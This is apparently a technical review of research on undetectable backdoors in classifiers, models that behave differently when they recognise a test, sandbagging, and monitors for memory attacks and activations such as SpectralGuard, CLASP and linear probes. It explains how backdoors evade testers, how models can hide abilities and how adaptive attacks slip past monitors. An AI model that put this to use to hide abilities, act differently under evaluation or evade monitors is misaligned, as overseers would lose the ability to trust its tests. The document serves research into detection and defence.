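The black-box result covers any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but it is infeasible to produce a valid one without the secret key. Such signatures exist if one-way functions exist.

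Any classifier can be altered so that it gives its original answer unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives an answer chosen by the holder of the signing key. A tester without the key who finds an input on which the two versions disagree has forged a signature, because that input must contain a valid one. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, however cleverly the tester searches. Accuracy tests also give the same results for both versions, because ordinary applications do not contain valid signatures. The altered model is therefore *identical in testing*, in the sense used earlier.

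A tester who can read the whole altered model still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the model contains only the public key. But the tester may notice a signature check, which a loan classifier has no legitimate use for. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to hide the check. If the bank finds the check, it could reject the model, or extract the public key and search incoming applications for valid signatures.

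The theorem also covers only tests run before the model is used. When an applicant uses the backdoor, the output changes from a refusal to an approval, and the bank has both the application and the decision on file. An input-output monitor could compare the decision with one from a second supplier's classifier, and a loan officer could review a sample of approvals. The proof does not rule out that these checks would catch the fraud, though they might miss it because a bad approval can look like an ordinary mistake.

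### Backdoors that full access does not reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove white-box undetectability for two simple types of network. One uses *Random Fourier Features*, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training, and only a simple classifier on top of it learns from the data. The company runs this method faithfully on the bank's data, but its "random" numbers contain a hidden pattern. To tell them from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems.

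The proof for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies instead on the presumed difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Sparse PCA is thought to be hard because it is thought to be hard to find a small group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

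Proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would not help the bank unless the proof also covered the source of randomness. So access to a model's internals does not protect against every backdoor. But the paper's summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad. Its result for all classifiers leaves open the possibility of detecting a backdoor by inspecting the model's internals, and the results that rule this out cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

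Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of these backdoors with two standard Python libraries. They found no sign of it in statistical tests of the weights or the outputs. A few tests add little to a proof that covers all efficient tests, and by default their tests used an approximation of the distribution in the proof. Their work is more useful for showing that the attack needs no specialised cryptographic software.

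The key to this backdoor may give the company nothing exclusive to sell, however. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to an input that work better than the planted one.

### Extensions to deeper networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to any neural network that its maker obfuscates after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand its code, which a company might want anyway to protect trade secrets. They assume a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which means that given two equivalent programs of the same size, nobody can feasibly tell which one the obfuscated code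 came from. An inspector can therefore no longer look for a suspicious check in the code. They also extend the result to language models, using methods for hiding messages in ordinary text.

The honest model in this comparison is obfuscated too, so a bank could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

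In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers of the kinds people use, including a vision transformer. Nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that normal training produces, so they compare the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has random noise added to some weights. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, an efficient tester's ability to tell the two apart approaches zero as the networks get wider.

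The noisy copy agreed with the original on at least 97 per cent of images in every experiment, so a backdoor detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. But a model repository that could recognise such noise could still reject every model containing it, and would probably reject few legitimate models.

Three published detectors did little better than guessing, with an average gap of 12 percentage points between true and false positive rates. An accuracy test would sometimes have done better. On photographs of house numbers, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, scored 94.3 per cent with noise alone and 85.2 per cent on average with the backdoor. A tester who had labelled images and knew what score to expect would notice many of these drops. The theorem applies in the limit of very wide networks and does not guarantee the same result for a network of this size. The vision transformer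 lost at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful for that model.

All of these proofs assume a tester with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues drop that assumption for a class of deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
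- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is then about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With hundredfold compression, this is on the order of 0.1, so even a detector with unlimited computing power could achieve a true positive rate only about 10 percentage points above its false positive rate.

Their backdoor also has a different effect. For any input, it lets its owner produce a distant one that the model treats as almost the same, rather than flip the answer with a small change. Such a pair could fool a system that matches images. Models of this class without the backdoor contain such pairs too, but finding them without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Finding a pair by brute force would therefore not show that anybody planted it.

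There is still no proof of undetectability for modern networks in general. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives one for an idealised setting but presents full white-box undetectability only as a conjecture. A general proof would probably require a mathematical description of how training distributes a network's weights, which nobody has.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

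The bank can stop a backdoor from working without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging its answers. This disrupts triggers that depend on small details. The bank must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can also prepare for it.

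Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, retraining on 1 per cent of the data cut one backdoor's success rate from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent, but two others still worked at least 99 per cent of the time.

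Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that black-box access can be enough to remove a backdoor if the correct answers have a suitable structure. A linear function $f$ illustrates the idea, because for any $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

If $f$ is linear, a user who wants $f(x)$ can pick $r$ at random, ask the model for $f(x + r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query is random on its own, so an attacker who chose $x$ cannot use it to pass a trigger to the model. If the model is right on nearly all random inputs, the result is nearly always right. Loan decisions have no obvious linear structure, so this method does not obviously apply to them.

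Any defence of this kind also has limits. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), when the trigger is random and computing power is unlimited, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but classes rich enough to support obfuscation cannot be defended.

### Models that can recognise a test

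A model might also behave well in tests and differently in use without anyone having planted a backdoor, if its training made it sensitive to signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can then reveal about a model's aims. The main theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
2. Some of the models under consideration can adjust their behaviour to signs that a test is under way.
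3. Two of these models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

The evaluator cannot determine which of the two models they have with any test confined to those situations, even by repeating it, because identical readings lead to identical verdicts.

The first premise is true of every real evaluation. The proof does not need the second premise, but it makes the third more plausible, because a model that recognises tests could pass them all and still behave differently elsewhere. The theorem therefore depends mainly on the third premise, and it does not estimate how common such pairs of models are. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

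A simulation shows how much two agents with similar test results can differ in deployment. The agents had to cross a grid that contained deadly lava. Guardrails always marked the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

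Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It learned to answer "refuse" when its system prompt stated that it was being evaluated and "comply" when the prompt stated that it was deployed. The answers were only labels and contained no harmful content. The table gives the results on new questions.

| System prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
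| Evaluation, wording from training | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment, wording from training | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Evaluation, reworded (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment, reworded (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The answers to the original evaluation prompt don't distinguish this model from one that always refuses. The experiment proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one.

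The behaviour was fragile. A tester who reworded the evaluation prompt would have seen about two thirds of the answers lose their required form, a clear sign of a problem. But "comply" never appeared in those answers, so the tester would not have learned what the problem was. Testing with the original deployment prompt would have revealed it immediately.

Making tests resemble real use limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between them. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

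$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2I}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. $I$ is the mutual information, or how much the model's input reveals about whether it is in a test. If half of all cases are tests and the input allows a correct guess 55 per cent of the time, $I$ is about 0.005 and TV is at most 0.10.

This limits the average difference, which can be small even when the worst case is serious. A backdoor trigger that appears in one of every million real uses barely affects $I$, but the model can still behave completely differently when the trigger appears.

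### Hiding an ability

Evaluators also test what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone build a weapon. A model *sandbags* when it deliberately performs below its ability. Mahran proves that a model that can make every distinction a weaker model makes could, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's answers. No evaluator could then tell the two apart from their behaviour, however skilled the evaluator or hard the questions. A good score therefore shows that a model has an ability, but a bad score doesn't show that it lacks the ability unless the evaluator can assume the model was trying.

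The proof shows only that such a set of answers exists. To produce it, a model would have to predict everything the weaker model does, including its mistakes, and Mahran leaves open whether a real model could compute this. But an inexact imitation would not prove sandbagging, because it may resemble some other model that is genuinely weak. To recognise sandbagging, an evaluator needs some idea of how genuinely weak models answer. One possible sign of sandbagging is that a model fails easy questions but correctly answers harder ones of the same kind.

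In the experiments Mahran reviews, sandbagging was often easy to disrupt. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of models told to underperform. Noise normally lowers scores, but here it raised them significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They often recovered the hidden ability by training the models further on a few good examples. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions by changing only the prompt, although one model's programming ability came back only with further training.

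Where a new prompt was enough, the imitation was inexact and a wider behavioural test exposed it. Adding noise and training further both change the model, so they can succeed even where Mahran's theorem shows that no test of the unchanged model can. Both methods require access to the weights or a provider who will make the changes.

### What behavioural tests can establish

A wider set of tests rules out more models. The two agents on the lava grid are indistinguishable as long as every test has guardrails, but testing them on a few dozen layouts without guardrails would almost certainly reveal the difference. If a model gives a harmful answer in a test, that also shows it can give one, whatever its aims and whether or not it recognised the test.

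Clean results can also put an upper limit on the rate of ordinary failures. If 3,000 requests drawn at random from real use produce no failure, the failure rate on such requests is below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. The content of these requests gives the model little sign that it is in a test, because they come from real use. This limit does not cover the loan classifier's backdoor, because applicants who use the backdoor do not send random applications.

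## Monitoring the memory of recurrent models

Tests before deployment cannot cover every document a model will later read, but a monitor running alongside the model could detect damage to its memory as it happens. Recurrent models seem well suited to this because a Mamba layer keeps all its memory in one hidden state of fixed size. Two detectors for memory attacks appeared in March 2026. SpectralGuard measures how fast the memory fades, and CLASP checks the outputs of Mamba's layers for traces of hostile phrases. Both achieve high scores, but the published tests do not show whether they detect lost memory or only unusual text.

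### How SpectralGuard works

*SpectralGuard* describes two versions of its monitor. The simpler one follows a single layer and repeats four steps for every token:

1. Compute the step size from the token, and from that the matrix $A_t$.
2. Estimate the spectral radius of $A_t$, which is the share of the slowest-fading number that survives this token.
3. Add the estimate to a list of the last ten.
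4. If the lowest value on the list is below 0.30, raise an alarm and stop before the token can change the memory or produce any output.

For step 2, Bonetto estimates the radius by multiplying a random list of numbers by $A_t$ three times and measuring how much it shrinks. Mamba does not need this shortcut, because its matrix is diagonal and the radius is the largest entry, as the paper acknowledges. The shortcut can also be inaccurate. With the values that Gu and Dao use at the start of training and a step size of 0.1, the true radius is 0.90, but the shortcut typically gives about 0.8. The paper reports much smaller errors, about a millionth in one test and 0.003 in another.

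The second version replaces the fixed limit on the radius with a logistic classifier. The classifier takes statistics on the radius from all 24 layers of Mamba-130M, multiplies each by a weight learned from labelled examples, and converts the sum into a probability of attack. The text lists three statistics per layer (the mean, the variance and the gap between the two largest eigenvalues), which would make 72 numbers, but the figures give 48. If attacked prompts in the training data happen to have a higher radius in some layer, the classifier will learn to treat a higher radius there as a sign of attack, because the design doesn't require it to associate attacks with a low radius.

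### Detection results

The main test used 250 sentences from Wikipedia and 250 attack prompts. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1, and the last row shows the score for flagging every prompt.

| Detector | Attacker | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralGuard, all layers | unaware of the monitor | 98% | 6% | 0.961 |
| SpectralGuard, all layers | knows the alarm threshold | 96% | 6% | 0.950 |
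| SpectralGuard, all layers | knows that it reads all layers | 80% | 10% | 0.842 |
| SpectralGuard, one layer | unaware | 70% | 67% | 0.619 |
| SpectralGuard, one layer | knows the alarm threshold | 30% | 32% | 0.370 |
| Size of internal activations | unaware | 51% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Perplexity filter on the output | unaware | 31% | 2% | 0.36 |
| Pattern filter on the output | unaware | 12% | not given | 0.13 |
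| Toxicity filter on the output | unaware | 5% | 1% | 0.06 |
| Flags everything | any | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |

The tests with adaptive attackers were smaller. If half of the 200 prompts in the hardest test were attacks, the true share of attacks caught could be between about 71 and 87 per cent. The main score of 0.961 may also be too high, because the counts behind it cover all 500 prompts and the paper does not specify a separate set for training the classifier.

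Flagging every prompt would score higher than the single-layer version and every output filter, because half of the prompts are attacks. The multi-layer classifier's large lead over the output filters is therefore weak evidence for internal monitoring. A toxicity filter detects abuse, a pattern filter detects known wording and a perplexity filter detects improbable text, but a model that has lost its memory tends to give a polite, fluent, wrong answer. None of these filters compares the answer with the question. Bonetto also trained the multi-layer classifier on examples of attacks, which the filters apparently did not have. The filters' reported precision also conflicts with their false alarm rates, as noted earlier for the perplexity filter.

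Bonetto took 50 attacks designed against the monitor on Mamba-130M and tried them on Mamba-2.8B. The larger model's single-layer monitor stopped 72 per cent of them, but it also flagged 72.4 per cent of harmless prompts, so the result probably reflects chance rather than robustness.

### What the classifier may be reading

If the attacks in these tests collapsed the model's memory, attacked prompts should have had a much lower radius. In the attack experiment described earlier, the average radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32. In the scaling tests, which used the same kinds of prompt as the main detection test, the average hardly changed.

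| Model | Mean radius, harmless | Mean radius, attacked | F1 with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.9086 | 0.9090 | 0.619 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.9205 | 0.9211 | 0.591 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.8787 | 0.8778 | 0.650 |

The attack prompts were texts with shuffled words. Bonetto does not report how well the model answered questions after processing them, so they may have done no damage.

The multi-layer classifier could still be detecting the collapse in deeper layers, which the single-layer monitor doesn't read because it uses only the first layer. Another experiment in the paper found radii below 0.30 in layers 4 to 10, compared with about 0.95 in layers 0 to 3, although an appendix places the sharp drop in layers 1 to 8. But if the radius in the middle layers really falls from about 0.96 to below 0.30, a simple threshold on one of those layers would separate nearly all attacks from harmless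 prompts, without a trained classifier. The paper reports no such test. Publishing the classifier's weights would also help, since they would show whether a lower radius in those layers makes the classifier more likely to flag a prompt as an attack.

To evade the monitor, the adaptive attacks kept the radius near or above its normal level. In the first adaptive test, the radius averaged 0.910 for attacks and 0.894 for harmless prompts. Bonetto argues that an attack that preserves the radius also preserves the memory, defeating its own purpose. If that is right, the adaptive prompts did little harm, and the classifier caught 80 per cent of them for some reason other than memory loss. If it is wrong, memory can fail while the radius looks normal. In either case, the score of 0.842 does not show that the monitor detects a collapse.

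The most likely alternative explanation is that the attacks and the harmless prompts were worded differently. Bonetto ran a similar protocol on GPT-2, a Transformer with no recurrent memory to collapse. Measurements from inside GPT-2 separated the attacks from the harmless prompts perfectly, but so did a control that used only the wording. The paper sensibly attributes the separation to the wording and draws no conclusion about Transformers. Wording could also explain the Mamba scores, for which the paper reports no wording-only control.

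A separate experiment on Mamba-1.4B measured how well a detector could identify attacks from their wording, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One family of attacks lowered the mean radius by 0.08 in its weakest version and by 0.56 in its strongest. The wording detector's AUC fell from 0.91 for the weakest version to 0.70 for the strongest. Within this family, then, the more damaging prompts were harder to detect from their wording, contrary to the trade-off Bonetto describes, in which more damage makes an attack less stealthy. An internal monitor would be most useful against such prompts, but the paper gives no SpectralGuard score for them.

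The best evidence for the radius itself comes from Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and attention. Attacks designed on Mamba-130M lowered Zamba2's mean radius from 0.294 to 0.256, as the theory predicts, and a threshold of 0.271 gave an F1 score of 0.891 on 250 prompts. However, the prompts may also have differed in wording, and Bonetto did not establish how much the attacks harmed Zamba2's answers. The default threshold of 0.30 is above the average for Zamba2's harmless prompts, so thresholds do not carry over between models.

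### The completeness theorem

*SpectralGuard* also offers a guarantee, Theorem 4, which assumes that every attack that lowers accuracy by more than 20 per cent pushes the radius to or below the alarm threshold for at least one token. The theorem concludes that the monitor catches all such attacks within its ten-token window, and that harmless inputs whose radius stays above the threshold never cause a false alarm. Both conclusions only restate how a threshold works, so the guarantee depends on the assumption, which Bonetto labels empirical.

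The paper's own data contradict its claim at the default threshold of 0.30. In the recall experiment described earlier, accuracy was below 30 per cent at radii under 0.85, so an attack that lowered the radius to 0.5 would ruin recall without setting off the alarm.

A higher threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. In a calibration test with preset collapse patterns, a threshold of 0.85 caught 96 per cent of attacks and flagged 6 per cent of harmless prompts. At 0.90, roughly where Bonetto locates the loss of memory, the monitor caught every attack but flagged 57 per cent of harmless prompts. The figures from a second calibration test, which appear to support a threshold of 0.30 with a perfect F1 score, cannot be right for this monitor. Raising the threshold can only add alarms, but the reported F1 score falls from 1.00 at 0.30 to 0.89 at 0.40 with no false alarms, which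 would mean that the monitor caught fewer attacks at the higher threshold.

The assumption can also fail because one slow-fading number is enough to keep the radius high. In *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, Das and Zhu propose fixing one dimension of the matrix as a perfect long-term memory channel, so that the model can cover a wider range of timescales. A channel that keeps everything has an eigenvalue of 1, so the radius would remain 1 even if an attack erased the rest of the memory. Bonetto concedes that attacks which corrupt selected dimensions and preserve the radius would evade the monitor. Tracking all the eigenvalues would detect some of these attacks, and would need no new mathematics because Mamba's matrix is diagonal.

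For designs with non-diagonal matrices, the radius may be a poor guide even to how long memory lasts. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that what remains after $k$ steps can shrink like $k^{m-1}\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the radius and $m$ measures how strongly the numbers in the memory interact. In Mamba, $m = 1$, so the decay is exponential. With $m = 2$, the factor $k^{m-1}$ is 20 after 20 steps.

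Bonetto supports the assumption with the experiment that capped the radius while the model ran. Capping it at 0.99 in one of the 24 layers was almost as damaging as capping it in all of them. Accuracy fell from 100 to 2 per cent in 100 trials, and caps of 0.90 or less cut it to zero. Lost memory could explain this, but the 0.99 cap removes at most an extra 1 per cent of the layer's memory per token, which would leave about 60 per cent after 50 tokens, and the other 23 layers keep their normal dynamics. The cap may instead have broken the model, which would explain such an abrupt failure at least as well. Asking the altered model questions that depend only on the last few tokens would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that has only lost old information should still answer them.

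### Activations that grow after a hostile phrase

A monitor can check the layers' outputs instead of the rate of forgetting. Le Mercier and colleagues recorded the output of each of the 64 layers, or blocks, of Mamba-2.8B at the token just after a hostile phrase. They reduced each output to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and compared the norms with the model's scores on their True/False benchmark. Across eight conditions (seven phrases and one prompt without any), larger norms in blocks 28 to 37 went with lower scores. The correlation at block 29 was −0.97, close to a perfect inverse relationship. They suggested an alarm based on these norms but did not build one.

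That correlation depended on the scoring error described earlier, which made one of the phrases look far more damaging than it was. The same phrase produced the largest norm at block 29 (12.06, compared with 9.49 without a phrase). With the corrected score, the correlation shrinks to between about −0.1 and −0.2. The other seven conditions alone still give a correlation of roughly −0.8 to −0.9, depending on which prompts one counts, so larger norms may accompany damage for many phrases. But an alarm based on block 29 would react most strongly to a phrase that did no significant harm.

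The first block's output does not reliably predict how much a phrase lowers the benchmark score either. An automated search found phrases after which this output was almost the same as if the model had never read the abstract. Most of these phrases lowered the score less than the handwritten ones did, so later blocks must also affect it.

### CLASP

CLASP screens a document before the protected model reads it. It runs the document through a separate copy of Mamba-2.8B and applies a classifier to that copy's block outputs. CLASP therefore works with any downstream model, but it never reads the protected model's state. If the protected model is a hybrid such as Jamba, the Mamba copy might lose information that Jamba retains.

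Le Mercier and colleagues chose the classifier's inputs by comparing block outputs on hostile and ordinary tokens in scientific abstracts. Thirteen positions in the output were among the 32 most active more often on hostile tokens, by at least 5 percentage points and, for the strongest, nearly 12. Most of the differences appeared in the last few blocks, although one position differed as early as block 28. Tracking these positions through the blocks where they differ gives 45 numbers per token. Another 364 summarise the outputs of 26 blocks with statistics such as the mean, the norm and several percentiles. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns these numbers into a score for each token, and CLASP flags a document if any token scores above a threshold.

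CLASP was trained and tested on copies of 2,483 résumés, using 15 hostile phrases and 15 harmless counterparts with the same formats and positions. The table gives results for whole documents, using the 200 most useful numbers.

| Phrases in the test | Attacks caught | Alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar from training | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.993 |
| One new phrase, average of 15 tests | 96.3% | 97.7% | 0.969 |
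| New group: direct commands to forget | 93.5% | 95.2% | 0.943 |
| New group: false system or error messages | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0.983 |
| New group: special markers and notices of deletion | 82.6% | 81.8% | 0.822 |

The three tests with a new group average 0.916. They are the most informative because software that searched for the 15 exact strings would score a perfect 1 when all the phrases are familiar.

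Even the tests with new phrases somewhat overstate how well CLASP handles them. When one phrase is new, the test set still includes documents with the other 14, which raises the average. The same probably applies to the new groups, because their test sets seem to combine the usual test files with those removed from training. Le Mercier and colleagues also used the test data to choose the best threshold for each test, which was 0.984 for familiar phrases but 0.894 for the new direct commands. An operator who had never seen such commands would have no reason to lower the threshold and would miss more of them.

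The harmless counterparts are a much stronger control than anything in the SpectralGuard tests. They rule out a detector that responds only to inserted text, unusual formatting or a suspicious position. The 13 positions were also mostly less active on harmless phrases than on ordinary text, but more active on hostile ones. However, the two sets of phrases differ in meaning, since the hostile phrases typically say that information is lost and the harmless ones that it is safe. A language model's activations reflect what a text means, so a classifier can separate the two sets without detecting any damage to memory.

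The damage measurements suggest that this is at least part of what happens. Two of CLASP's hostile phrases caused no significant loss of accuracy in Mamba-2.8B, and one of its "harmless" phrases, mentioned earlier, did most of the damage that its hostile counterpart did. A perfect detector of memory damage would therefore classify these phrases differently from their labels and get a lower F1 score than CLASP.

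CLASP's mistakes also suggest that it responds to wording. Its most confident errors involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words that label a speaker, all of which occur in honest résumés. The word "Write" set off several false alarms without appearing in any hostile phrase. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that Mamba learned to associate writing with erasure from computer code, where opening a file in write mode erases its contents. This is a guess, but it is another explanation based on what words mean. They warn that such errors could affect applicants unevenly, depending on their writing style or linguistic background, and recommend human review of every alarm.

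A detector of hostile wording can still be valuable. An employer may want to know that an applicant tried to manipulate the software, even if the attempt failed. But a good text classifier might detect this equally well, and Le Mercier and colleagues did not test one. Nor did they test CLASP on other kinds of document or against attackers who knew how it worked.

### A comparison that would settle the question

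To test whether a monitor detects lost memory, researchers have to vary the memory and the wording separately. Because they control the hidden state, they can erase it directly while the model reads ordinary text, or let the model read a hostile phrase and then restore the state saved just before the phrase.

| Text | Memory | Detector of hostile wording | Detector of memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|
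| ordinary | intact | no alarm | no alarm |
| ordinary | erased | no alarm | alarm |
| hostile phrase | restored | alarm | no alarm |
| hostile phrase | damaged | alarm | alarm |

The second and third rows matter most. CLASP would produce the same result whether the protected model's memory was intact or erased, because it reads only the document. SpectralGuard might also miss a direct erasure, because it monitors the rate of forgetting and not the memory itself. Either monitor could still help against attacks that arrive as text, so a second test with realistic prompts is needed.

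In that test, researchers should label each prompt by the damage it does. They can ask the model questions about earlier text with and without the inserted phrase, and count the phrase as harmful only if it lowers accuracy. The harmless prompts should include suspicious phrases that do no damage, and boundaries between unrelated documents, where a well-trained Mamba may have learned to forget earlier text. Researchers should train four detectors on the same examples: a classifier that reads the prompt, a monitor that checks the answer against the prompt, a classifier that reads a separate model's activations, as in CLASP, and a classifier that reads the protected model's own state. They should exclude whole groups of phrases and types of document from training, and set each detector's threshold before the test to give the same false positive rate, say 1 per cent. About 430 harmful prompts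 per detector would usually be enough to distinguish a detector that catches 95 per cent of them from one that catches 90 per cent.

In principle, a text classifier with access to the model's weights and enough computing power could match the internal monitor. In practice, evaluations should test whether adding the monitor to the best text classifier catches harmful prompts that the classifier misses, without raising more false alarms. They should also test adaptive attacks against each detector alone and against the two combined, and count an evasion as a success only if the prompt still damages the model's memory.

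## Monitoring the activations of large language models

The tests of SpectralGuard and CLASP did not compare them with a good text classifier. Anthropic and Google have published such comparisons for Transformers, using monitors built for their own products. A Transformer has no single hidden state to watch, so developers mostly use labelled examples to find which combinations of its activations matter. The resulting monitors detect harmful requests about as well as some text classifiers while using a tiny fraction of the computation. There is less evidence that they detect things a reader of the text could not.

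### How a linear probe works

The most common monitor of activations is the linear probe. According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to ask whether a layer's activations contained facts about language, such as a word's syntactic category. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

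The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a model has only two activations and a developer has four labelled texts.

| Text | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score with weights 1 and −1 and constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| harmless | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| harmful | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| harmful | 5 | 5 | +1 |

No threshold on $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, but a threshold on the weighted sum separates them easily.

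Training converts each score $s$ into a probability of harm, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The language model itself does not change. A new text with activations of 3 and 3.4 would score 0.6, a probability of about 65 per cent. The probe would flag it at a threshold of 0 but not at 0.8. To choose the threshold, a developer can run the probe on many harmless texts and pick the value that flags a tolerable share of them, such as 0.1 per cent.

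A probe scores each token separately, so whether it detects an attack depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens that score +5, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the attack. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives the prompt a score of +5.

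In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in practice. A linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts. Another linear probe, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 2 per cent of the long attacks but flagged 14 per cent of harmless long prompts, probably because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. The design they chose for further tests adds a small neural network and uses the highest-scoring window of ten tokens. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

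### Anomaly detectors

A probe is trained on examples of what it should detect, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what normal activations look like and flags any that are far from them. Suppose that in thousands of harmless texts, $x_2$ is always close to $x_1 + 2$, as it is for the two in the table. The two harmful texts depart from this pattern by 2, so a detector that flags departures greater than 1 would catch both without having been trained on any attacks.

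A text with activations of 0 and 5 departs from the pattern by 3, so the anomaly detector flags it, but the probe gives it a score of −4 and lets it pass. The anomaly detector is right if the text is a new kind of attack, but has raised a false alarm if the text is a harmless letter in a language that was rare in the training data. An anomaly detector measures how unusual the activations are, which is a good guide to harm only if harmless use is fairly uniform. The users of a general chatbot write about almost anything, so false alarms are likely to be a bigger problem there than in a model that does one narrow job.

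### Tools that translate activations into text

Some tools produce words rather than the single number that a probe or anomaly detector gives, and those words can reveal something that nobody thought to ask about. The simplest is the logit lens, which computes token scores from an earlier layer's activations in the same way that the model computes them from the last layer's. This gives a list of the highest-scoring words for that layer.

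Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages many measurements of how small changes in activations carry through the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these measurements are very noisy. Their newer version sorts activations into clusters, averages the measurements for each cluster separately and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

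Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole descriptions. They train two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The pair is rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so leaving important information out of the description lowers the reward.

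This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, or the first could add plausible details that do not affect the reconstruction. In tests on three Claude models, however, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example by mentioning a user's occupation when the context implied it. A monitor could pass such descriptions to an ordinary text classifier, but its accuracy would then depend on the accuracy of the descriptions.

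### Three benefits that need different evidence

Arguments for internal monitoring often run together three benefits. A study can demonstrate one of them without demonstrating the others.

| Possible benefit | What a study would have to show |
|---|---|
| Information absent from the output | The monitor detects something that a capable reader of the output cannot |
| Earlier warning | The monitor raises its alarm before a text monitor with the same false positive rate does |
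| Cheaper detection | The monitor makes about as few mistakes as a text monitor but needs less computation |

If a probe catches the same harmful requests as a text classifier while using less compute, that is a good reason to use the probe. However, this result does not show whether the probe can detect attacks that leave the text unchanged.

### An alteration that models did not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can report a change in their own computation. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models as they processed benchmark questions, then asked each model whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs used the same question but left the activations unchanged, so a model that always answered "yes" would gain no credit.

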